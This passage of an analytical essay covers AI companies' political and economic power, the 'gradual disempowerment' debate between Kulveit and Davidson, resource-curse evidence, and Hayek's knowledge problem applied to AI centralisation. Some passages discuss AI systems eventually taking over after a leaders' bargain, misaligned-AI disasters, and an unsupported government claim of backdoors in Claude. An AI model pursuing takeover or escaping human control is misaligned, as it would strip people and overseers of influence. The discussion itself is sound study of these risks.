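Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Hegseth's ban would have done more damage than losing the Pentagon's business alone, because it applied to any military contractor that used Claude for civilian work. Yet Anthropic held out, and in November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

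Neither side got the contract it wanted, but each could survive without the other. A city benefits office could neither threaten to compel production nor persuade three rival companies to adapt their models for it.

### From economic weight to politics

AI companies can also influence the laws that govern them. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Election spending is far larger. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI rules. The industry is therefore funding both sides of the debate over regulation, though unequally.

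These sums indicate what donors want, but they do not prove that donors get it. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress. In three-quarters of cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against what donors wanted. Contributions may do more to secure meetings. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reported an experiment with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the office knew that the people asking to meet were donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

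Companies also hire former officials who know how government works. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence. Former officials can help a company understand the rules or weaken them. Zier's career is not evidence that OpenAI got better terms.

The industry's importance to growth gives it structural power as well. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up only about 4 percent of the economy. Growth probably depended on AI less than that figure suggests, because much of the equipment was imported and, without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have encouraged other investment.

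Even so, officials did not always spare AI companies in 2026. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, with the price already falling, Michael said on television that the company was still a supply-chain risk. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who was worried about the share price, complained about the timing: "Maybe not the day to be on CNBC." That same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices.

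Governments may depend on AI companies more for information than for money. Anthropic briefed senior officials about Mythos before it let outsiders use the model, and a June executive order set up voluntary testing of companies' advanced models. Marciniak explains that outside researchers often cannot check a company's claims because they lack the computing power to reproduce the work. For example, Anthropic says that some organisations in its pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. According to unwire.hk, the organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. An official deciding how widely to allow such a model would need to know both.

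A company can mislead regulators by playing down a danger to avoid a rule, or by exaggerating the danger if the rule would burden smaller rivals more.

Governments can test AI models themselves. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each Claude model before use, without Anthropic's supervision. Yet officials did not use this independent evidence when they warned of possible "backdoors" in Claude in the four-page memo behind the California designation. The memo described no technical means by which Anthropic could use a backdoor, and the government's lawyers later backed away from the claim.

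## Could people lose influence even if no provider seeks power?

An official who approves four hundred AI-written drafts in a morning loses control even though no supplier has threatened anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four other researchers argue that something similar could happen to whole societies, with people losing most of their influence over the economy, the state and culture because AI does the work that once required them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues defended the claim again in *Position* at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in July 2025.

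### The argument

People influence their society partly on purpose, as when they vote, strike or stop buying a product, and partly by being useful. A government that wants tax revenue needs healthy, educated workers, and a company that wants sales needs customers who earn wages. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and for over a century about 60 percent of national output has gone to pay for labour. Kulveit and his co-authors think we overlook the influence that comes from being useful because we have never lived without it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

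1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
2. AI could replace people in almost all of this work.
3. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace them, because those that hold back fall behind.
4. Once these systems no longer need people, votes and purchases alone may not keep them serving people.
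5. A loss of influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. People could therefore permanently lose influence over all three, even if nobody intends it and no AI system seeks power.

The risk depends largely on whether AI could replace people almost everywhere. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. The paper claims that AI could do the new work too. If people keep an advantage in a third of all jobs, governments and companies will still need them.

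The claim about competition is easier to accept. Employers have to pay workers at least the minimum wage and often social insurance contributions, but they owe neither for an AI model. A firm that has people review every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Students who expect AI to take over an occupation will train for something else, which leaves employers with fewer skilled workers and another reason to automate.

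Influence in one part of society can be used to gain influence in another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes. An AI company could likewise use its profits to win looser rules, which would bring it more profit. But people can also use politics and law to correct economic problems, as voters and courts did when they eventually restricted tobacco. There is reason to expect things to get worse only if people become less able to make such corrections as their work loses its value.

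### Richer but less important

People could lose influence while getting richer, which *Gradual Disempowerment* calls relative disempowerment. They would live well but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet even basic needs.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and people receive all of it as income. Over several decades, output grows to 10,000 and people's income to 200. At constant prices they can buy twice as much, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100 percent to 2 percent, so companies build most new power stations, ports and factories for other customers. If food, housing and energy originally cost people 20, and AI companies' demand for land and electricity raises those prices twentyfold, the same necessities cost 400, which is twice what people earn.

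David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, described a similar sequence to Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025. He expects services and most goods to become much cheaper at first, and thinks people might live comfortably for a long time. In his account, the danger comes later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or power becomes scarce. The example above leaves open who receives the other 9,800, and critics of the argument focus on this.

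People could lose influence over culture in the same way. The paper compares their future position with that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce more elaborate art and share it more widely than before but have little influence over the states they live in. Worse, harmful ideas could spread more freely. A movement that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading its ideas regardless of what happened to its followers.

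### Why a government might need its citizens less

The paper describes three ways a state depends on its people. The most familiar is that it needs their taxes. It also needs soldiers and police, who can stand aside during a revolt or refuse to fire on a crowd. Drones and automated surveillance would leave fewer people able to refuse. Finally, the state needs people to write, interpret and enforce the law, and officials can use discretion when a rule would produce an absurd result. If AI systems drafted laws too complex for anyone to understand unaided, citizens might need another AI system to learn their rights.

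A hypothetical country collects $100 billion a year in revenue. As AI replaces workers, wage taxes fall from $60 billion to $10 billion, and taxes on AI companies' profits make up the $50 billion difference.

| | Today | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Wage taxes | $60 billion | $10 billion |
| Taxes on AI profits | $5 billion | $55 billion |
| Other taxes | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| Extra wage tax from a $1 billion training programme | $1.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
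| Wage tax lost if half of all workers strike for a month | $2.5 billion | about $0.4 billion |
| Tax lost if a company that pays a fifth of AI taxes leaves | $1 billion | $11 billion |

Suppose a training programme raises wages, and therefore wage taxes, by 2 percent. Today it brings in $200 million more than it costs. Later it loses $800 million a year, although it helps each worker just as much. By then, a single AI company pays more tax than all the country's workers combined. An honest finance minister who looked only at revenue would cut the training and do a great deal to keep the company.

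The election law is the same in both columns, so every adult still has a vote and a government that cuts training can still lose office. But the government later risks less revenue if it ignores its citizens between elections or stops holding fair ones. If it cancelled an election today, strikes and emigration would threaten the source of 60 percent of its revenue. Later they would threaten 10 percent directly, plus some of the sales taxes included under other taxes. Even those sales taxes give citizens little leverage if most people live on government payments, because the government is only getting back some of its own money.

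Pensioners are a good counterexample to the argument that people lose influence when the state stops needing their work. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work and seldom riot but vote in large numbers. A defender of the argument could reply that working people also support pensions, because they have parents and expect to retire, and that the state still needs those workers. Pensions therefore show that votes can protect people who don't work while the state needs others who do. No country has yet tested whether votes would still protect people if the state needed hardly anyone's work.

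*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is named after this change in incentives. It argues that states and companies that live on income from AI will invest less in people because they will get little return from doing so. The paper focuses on what powerful people and organisations would do to everyone else, while Kulveit et al. claim that the powerful could lose control too.

### Does oil money weaken democracy?

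"Intelligence curse" is a play on "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals are often worse governed because of it. The nearest real equivalent to the later budget is a rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on its citizens' work. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government, which resembles relative disempowerment. But a few striking cases aren't enough to show that oil money is the reason.

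In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for income and other differences. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, inside and outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. First, governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which dampens demands for a vote. Second, they can pay for stronger security forces. Third, growth from oil may not bring the social changes, such as better education, that tend to lead to democracy. The first two closely match what Kulveit and his co-authors fear from AI.

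But comparisons between countries can mislead. Suppose one country has oil and a king, and its neighbour has neither. Oil money may have kept the king in power, or a history of weak institutions may explain both why the monarchy survived and why no other industry grew up to make oil less important. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to separate these possibilities by following the same countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, to see whether they became less democratic as they relied more on resources. One of their measures was the share of government revenue that came from resources, which is close to what changes in the invented budget. They found no harmful effect, and some tests suggested that resources had helped democracy.

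*Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, similarly found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on a standard democracy score, civil liberties or political rights. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied to Haber and Menaldo in 2014 that the effect of oil had changed over time. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of that profit, and Andersen and Ross argue that since about 1980 oil has clearly made transitions to democracy less likely. Assuming one constant relationship over two centuries would hide this change.

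Researchers also disagree because they ask different questions. Most studies score how democratic a country is, which doesn't separate whether dictatorships become democratic from whether democracies survive. Political scientists who separated these questions, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, found that reliance on natural resources makes a dictatorship less likely to become a democracy but does little to endanger an existing democracy. Norway, for instance, was a democracy before it found oil and still is.

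The record of oil states therefore gives more reason to worry about people who already live under authoritarian governments than about citizens of established democracies. It might understate the danger from AI, because even the richest oil state has needed people to staff its army, police and ministries. Andersen and Ross's reply also suggests that it matters who collects the profits. If the AI companies pay their taxes abroad, a government that loses its wage taxes will be short of money and still depend on its citizens.

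### Would people still own everything?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's essay on AI-enabled coups, has made the most detailed objections to the argument. He accepts that people might stop earning wages, but points out that the profits will go to companies' owners, who are people. In the earlier example, people would own the missing 9,800, and AI systems could invest it for them.

Kulveit answers that people may struggle to choose the right investments while the economy is changing radically, and that ownership can become nominal. His example is Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a large say in what customs to collect and could spend the money, but today almost all that remains of that power is the mention of the king in the office's name. Duvenaud adds that the English aristocracy owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but still mostly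 missed out on the wealth it created.

These examples are weaker than they look, because power passed from kings and landowners to other people, and kings did not lose it quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688. Duvenaud also admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small share of the wealth.

Davidson seems right that people who own assets could avoid losing out, provided the law still protects their ownership. But this does little for people who own almost nothing. A household with $10,000 invested at a 10 percent return receives $1,000 a year, which doesn't replace a wage. One defender of the argument also noted that most people in North America had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 weakens that example, though earlier investors had already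 made much of the gain.

### Could the state share out the money?

Davidson suggests that taxes could support people without wealth. Even if AI systems themselves earned money, a government could tax more than half of it and distribute the revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this would only move the problem to the state, because people would come to depend on the government for income just as it stopped needing their taxes.

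Davidson asks what would be new about people depending on the state for their income, since wages and savings already depend on it to enforce contracts and property rights. The best reply is that work gives people a fallback. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing to live on. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

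Davidson suggests that the state could give every citizen a one-time sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. This would partly address the concern, because politicians would not have to renew everyone's income each year. A government could still change the law and take the investments back, but seizing millions of people's property is more conspicuous, and usually harder to defend in court, than letting inflation erode a benefit.

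### Whom would obedient AI serve?

Davidson also thinks that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what the people responsible for it want, would remove much of the danger. A president or company director could ask a truthful AI adviser whether they would lose power on their current course, and change direction if so. Davidson adds that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI were more competent and better motivated than the officials it replaced.

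Kulveit asks whom a government's AI systems would be aligned with. If they serve the state as an institution, elected politicians may end up approving whatever the systems recommend. If they serve the president personally, the country has moved towards a dictatorship. Davidson replies that officials would foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals. He also asks why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

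Neither has settled the matter, but the benefits office example suggests one way Davidson's hope could fail. When a manager there raises the cut-off to save money, the obedient model follows the manager's target rather than the purpose of the law. Officials could correct this, but only if they noticed it and wanted to.

The two also disagree about culture. Davidson expects people with money to choose films, news and AI companions that are good for them, and expects others to copy those who flourish. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want. His example is people in India and Pakistan with very little money who run anonymous social media accounts that have influenced what Elon Musk thinks. So wealth does not guarantee control over one's opinions, although Musk has not lost his wealth or power because of his beliefs.

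### Is this really about a few people gaining power?

Davidson's broadest objection is that the convincing versions of the argument reduce to more familiar worries, either that AI systems are misaligned or that a small group of people ends up in control. He can see how states and companies might stop caring about most citizens, but not why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power too. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses out is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI.

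Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much control leaders have. Someone nominally in charge of a large state or company often serves the organisation more than it serves them. Another co-author suggests that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI systems take over. Rivals who refused might lose out in the meantime.

Davidson makes the stronger case on whether every human being would lose influence, because leaders who understood the danger would have a strong motive to stop it and only a few others to negotiate with. But it makes little difference to citizens, small firms and elected parliaments whether the influence they lose passes to a few executives or to nobody. Davidson and Kulveit largely agree that governments could lose their reason to look after ordinary people, which is the part of the argument that matters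 most for democracy.

Davidson also thinks that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. Kulveit and his co-authors answer that a country that restrains AI may fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in places where people have the least say. This explains why one country might hesitate to act alone, but explains less clearly why voters would accept the result while their votes and wages still counted. Voters would have fewer chances to respond if the change were fast. If wage taxes fell from 60 to 10 percent of revenue over thirty years, a country with elections every four years would hold seven or eight elections in that time. If the fall took five years, it would hold one or two.

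### With many providers or few

Gradual disempowerment can happen without the concentrated supply, difficult switching and leverage that underlie concerns about dependence on AI providers. Even if fifty companies sold equally good models and customers could switch between them in an hour, employers would still replace workers and revenue from wage taxes would still fall. A second supplier protects a bank against a price rise but does not help the people the bank no longer employs.

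Competition could even speed the process up, because cheap AI replaces workers sooner. A monopolist that charged high prices would slow it down.

The loss of wage taxes weakens citizens however many AI companies there are, but concentration also gives each company more of the structural power that Lindblom described. In the later budget, AI companies pay $55 billion in tax. If five equal companies pay it, each can threaten to take away $11 billion, and a minister will think hard before offending any of them. With fifty equal companies, that threat would shrink to $1.1 billion.

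Dependence on an AI provider can also do harm even when nearly everybody still has a job and pays taxes. For example, a benefits office could suddenly lose access to the model it relies on.

### What do experts expect?

Nobody has a good way to calculate how likely gradual disempowerment is. Duvenaud told Wiblin he sees a 70 to 80 percent chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what people value. That figure also covers faster disasters, since he thinks the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment followed by an alignment failure. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a related scenario, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but calls it a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would do great damage.

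Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts on a related question in a larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, including power centralisation, which the researchers defined as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful systems.

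On average, the experts who rated this risk gave it an 18 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 25 percent) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and organisations took no further measures against it. With practical, cost-effective measures, they put it at 11 percent. Of the whole panel, 23.5 percent named power centralisation among their three greatest concerns, a share second only to that for weapons and cyberattacks.

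The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. A loss of $100 billion is far more likely than such a collapse, so 18 percent is not the experts' estimate of the chance that democracy will fail. The experts rated only risks they claimed to know about, so the most worried may have been overrepresented. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

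The panel also judged whether some groups would gain too much power within five years, whereas in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, people in general lose influence, perhaps over decades, even if no group gains it. Saeri and colleagues mention the argument about human labour but did not ask the experts about it. An expert who shared Davidson's view could consider power centralisation likely and gradual disempowerment very unlikely.

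## Does AI remove Hayek's objection to central direction?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that people at the centre know too little to run everything well. This is one reason to expect control to stay spread out. If AI can collect and use the knowledge that planners lacked, a ministry, a head office or perhaps an AI provider could direct many people's work without making the mistakes Hayek expected.

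### The dispute over planning

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not use its resources efficiently. If the state owned every mine and factory, nobody would trade in machines or steel, so these would have no market prices. Planners choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one could not tell which would cost society more. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) recount in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. In Lange's scheme, the board would raise a price when it saw a shortage and lower it when it saw a surplus.

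Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no planning board could have the knowledge needed to direct an economy, because that knowledge is dispersed among many people and cannot be gathered in one place. This is now known as the knowledge problem. He granted that a panel of experts might master most scientific knowledge. But businesses also need knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship is about to sail half empty, and these facts can change before a report reaches the planners. Statistics are a poor substitute because statisticians group together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do.

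Some of this knowledge is also tacit. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong as a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She could not list everything that made her suspicious.

Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide. That person can learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy from prices. His example was tin. Suppose a can maker, a glassmaker and a solder maker each use 10 tonnes a year, and a mine closes, leaving 20 tonnes for all three. Replacing a tonne of tin would cost the can maker an extra $2,000, the glassmaker $8,000 and the solder maker $20,000. If the price of tin rises by $3,000 a tonne, only the can maker switches, at an extra cost of $20,000. None of the three has to know why tin is scarce or what the others could use instead. A planner who didn't know their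 costs and cut each one's supply by a third would make them spend an extra $100,000 on substitutes.

Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", according to the Cosmos Institute. But a faster computer would not have answered Hayek's objection, because it does not supply the missing facts. AI might supply them, because it can learn from conversations, pictures and records that nobody has turned into statistics. Robson and Tosi's *AI and Political Economy* quotes the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who calls AI the first real alternative to market signals.

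### Who should own the café?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig examine this possibility with a model of ownership inside a firm. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers, and whoever owns a café decides anything the contracts leave open. The three parties first agree who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they bargain over the proceeds. Owning her café gives a manager a reason to make this effort, because she could still use what she had learned if she fell out with headquarters.

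The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), measures how much more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters can direct both cafés together instead of only one. It is at least 1. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the share of that effort's value that a manager with her own café could produce without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose an extra hour spent learning about customers produces $60 when a manager and headquarters work together with one café. If λ is 2, the hour produces $120 when headquarters can use both cafés. If α is 0.2, it produces $12 for a manager who owns her café and works alone.

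The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing what a group produces. Each party receives the average of what its arrival adds, taken over every order in which the three could arrive. In half of these orders, the manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone, which is nothing if she doesn't own her café. In a sixth, she arrives when only headquarters is there. In the remaining third, she arrives last and adds the same amount whoever owns the cafés, so these orders don't affect the comparison.

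If the manager owns her café, she can expect a sixth of $60 plus half of $12 for her extra hour, which comes to $16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can expect a sixth of $120, or $20. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make the effort. In general, it does so when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to:

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also tries harder when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. With λ at 2 and α at 0.2, the right-hand side is 1.6 and the condition holds. If α is 0.5, it is 2.5 and the condition fails. Either form of ownership could be better in that case, because the manager would try harder if she owned her café, headquarters would try harder if it owned both, and the formula does not show which effect is larger.

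All this assumes that headquarters can obtain what the managers know. If it can't, a café is useless to headquarters without the manager who knows its customers. Owning the other café then adds nothing to what headquarters and one manager can do together, so the multiplier no longer helps.

| | Manager's reward if headquarters owns both cafés | Manager's reward if she owns hers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge can be transferred, α = 0.2 | $20 | $16 |
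| Knowledge can be transferred, α = 0.5 | $20 | $25 |
| Knowledge cannot be transferred, α = 0.2 | $10 | $16 |
| Knowledge cannot be transferred, α = 0.5 | $10 | $25 |

When knowledge cannot be transferred, the managers have a stronger incentive if they own the cafés, while headquarters has the same incentive whoever owns them. Local ownership is therefore better, however large λ is. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's argument.

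They think AI is undermining the premise of Hayek's objection, that local knowledge can't be transferred to a central authority. A model can learn an experienced worker's methods from transcripts, and Walmart's head office can learn from sales data what only a local shopkeeper used to know about customers' tastes. Once knowledge can be transferred, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

AI also lets headquarters handle more information at once. If there are N similar cafés and headquarters can handle only K of them, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés, λ = 2 and α = 0.2, the condition holds only if headquarters can handle at least 61 of them.

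The model is mainly about how hard people try. It assumes that headquarters makes good use of what it learns, which Hayek would have disputed.

### Evidence from earlier computers

Companies centralised decisions well before today's AI. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, used computers to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent, and that firms which invested heavily in information technology grew larger.

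The two company histories support the theory better than the market shares do, because a firm can grow by buying its rivals and still let shop managers choose their own stock. Some of the growth in large chains came from private-equity firms buying up small businesses, possibly for financial reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They suggest testing whether firms that adopt AI move decisions to the centre.

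They also cite Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model ran a small shop in 2025 and failed to make a profit. That model was much weaker than those on sale now, so the result is poor evidence of what AI can do today.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local. AI may handle rare cases badly because it has few examples to learn from, laws may require a person to decide, and people may want a human judge or doctor. Local managers may also do better in turbulent times, when they have to react quickly. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy.

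### Knowledge can also leave headquarters

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to their chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. A café chain's head office knows how to run a marketing campaign and manage suppliers, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI can transfer knowledge, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock with AI, and might no longer need the chain.

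Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation task. He notes that millions of small sellers use Amazon's marketplace or Shopify for payments and logistics but make their own business decisions. Whether AI spreads power this way depends on who has access to it. By late 2024, 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. Goldfarb writes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason to expect more powerful AI to spread less widely.

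Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move outwards from headquarters, but expect central control to keep its advantage where coordination matters a lot. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the size of λ and α, which nobody seems to have measured for firms using modern AI. Goldfarb's argument implies a higher α, since a café owner with a good AI model can do more without headquarters. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the example, the case for central ownership is no longer clear.

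A café owner who leaves a chain and runs her business with a rented AI model no longer depends on headquarters, but she now depends on the model's provider. She is better off if she can change providers more easily than she could leave the chain.

### Can AI know what nobody has tried?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat local knowledge as something that already exists and that a manager can hand over. The Cosmos Institute objects that markets create much of the knowledge they use. In 1979 Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched the Walkman although the company's research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Consumers could not have told a planner how much they wanted a Walkman, because many started to want one only after it existed.

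The example is better evidence for experimentation than for local control. Morita was at the top of Sony, a large company, and he overruled people below him. A central planner with AI could run experiments too, perhaps thousands at once. But Sony was risking its own money, its rivals could bet on something else, and customers could refuse to buy. A planner who controlled every producer would find it harder to learn from failure, because customers would have nowhere else to go and officials might not want to admit a mistake.

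The claim that machines cannot acquire tacit knowledge is weaker. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, and some cars now drive themselves. The Cosmos Institute replies that judging a borrower requires an understanding of people and their obligations that driving does not. That may be true, but a bank doesn't need its model to have that understanding if the model predicts who will repay as accurately as the bank's manager does.

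The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that AI cannot predict systems whose parts influence one another well enough to plan an economy, according to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025). But businesses in a market can't predict them either. The comparison between central planning and markets depends more on how quickly mistakes are noticed and corrected under each.

AI might also reduce the amount of new knowledge people produce. *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge* summarises a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge. If accurate AI replaces that effort, people may stop replenishing what is shared. The essay argues against this conclusion because people also learn for reasons other than efficiency. If the model is right, though, managers could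 stop producing new knowledge within a few years of headquarters collecting everything they knew.

Acemoglu (2023) had earlier argued that giving a central authority so much power would be dangerous even if AI could do all of a market's calculations. His example is the famine of the early 1930s, in which five million Ukrainians died. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as he could. Hayek's knowledge problem is a reason to expect central control to work badly for the public, but it doesn't stop a ruler who has other aims.

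Acemoglu also doubted that AI markets would keep information dispersed. He named Google and Microsoft as the companies leading the technology's development, and feared that much of humanity might end up getting its information from a single model. He therefore favoured regulation to protect decentralisation, although people have long used Hayek's arguments against regulation. The leading companies have changed since 2023 and customers have more good models to choose from, so his fear of a single model looks less pressing now, but his point that regulation can protect decentralisation doesn't depend on that fear.

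### A contest between a planner and a market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared planning and markets in simulated economies with 150 industries and 140 firms. The planner saw demand with an error of about 3 percent and calculated how much each industry had to produce, including what other industries needed from it. For instance, if power stations use steel and steelworks use electricity, delivering 100 units of electricity to households requires generating more than 100.

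For ten rounds, firms in the market version responded to prices that rose when goods were short. A second market had smoother prices and more protection against shortages. The simulation then combined eleven kinds of harm, including unmet demand, inequality and corruption, into a single loss score.

| | Planner | Market | Market with more protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
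| Average loss in five more economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Essential demand unmet in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner won in all fifteen economies and in another hundred that Fernández Salguero generated as a check. But he explains that the design heavily favoured the planner. In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 industries had no firms, and none could enter. Unlike the markets, the planner followed a rule that raised essential supplies towards 94 percent of demand, which directly improved its score. The code also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.

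Most importantly for Hayek's argument, the planner received information about local conditions that was supposed to be hidden. The simulation therefore assumes that most of the knowledge problem is already solved. Fernández Salguero concludes that the simulation does not show planning to be superior. Despite the paper's title, it also doesn't test polycentric planning, in which regional and local bodies make their own decisions and a centre coordinates them.

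The exercise does suggest that calculation is no longer the main obstacle. In a separate test, solving the equations for a network of 2,600 industries took less than a hundredth of a second. Getting accurate information from people who may have reasons to hide it is much harder.

### From headquarters to AI provider

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model needs several further premises to show that an AI provider would come to direct its customers. In the model, headquarters gains control by owning the cafés, whereas a provider sells a service to separate firms that own their assets.

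The provider would first have to obtain its customers' local knowledge and keep it up to date. A customer can prevent this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, or with a contract that bars the provider from keeping or training on the customer's data, if the provider complies. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger DBx (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines has cited Hayek to argue that a "centralized intelligence" would struggle to gather such knowledge.

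The provider would also have to gain more from using this knowledge against its customers, or in place of them, than from selling them a service. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) shows how this could happen between separate firms. In the paper's example, a wholesaler makes a product and a retailer knows the local customers. Each controls something essential, so they split the revenue equally. Then the wholesaler learns to predict local demand as well as the retailer can. It now needs only the retailer's labour, and pays just enough to cover its cost.

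Scaled up to dollars, the example gives these results:

| | Retailer has the local knowledge | Wholesaler has it too |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Retailer's gain after the cost of its effort | $30,000 | $0 |
| Wholesaler's gain after the cost of its effort | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Total gain | $60,000 | $80,000 |

The total gain rises by a third, but the retailer's share disappears. An insurer whose AI provider had learned to assess damaged roofs could end up in the retailer's position. But the example has only one wholesaler. If several had the same knowledge, competition would probably pass much of the gain to shoppers, though the retailer still might not get its share back.

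Next, the provider would need the power to make decisions for its customers. It could buy their businesses or use its leverage to impose terms on them. A platform could also control how its customers use AI. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that someone may be entitled to use an account while the platform decides whether an AI agent may operate it. For example, a seller on an online marketplace would still choose her own prices but might have to use the platform's agent to change them.

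Finally, customers would have to be unable or unwilling to leave, and courts and regulators would have to let the arrangement continue. This is not likely now for a customer that has kept its own data and can switch, because the supply of models is not concentrated enough. It is more plausible for an office that has lost its fallback, or for a small firm that relies on one platform for its sales, data and AI.

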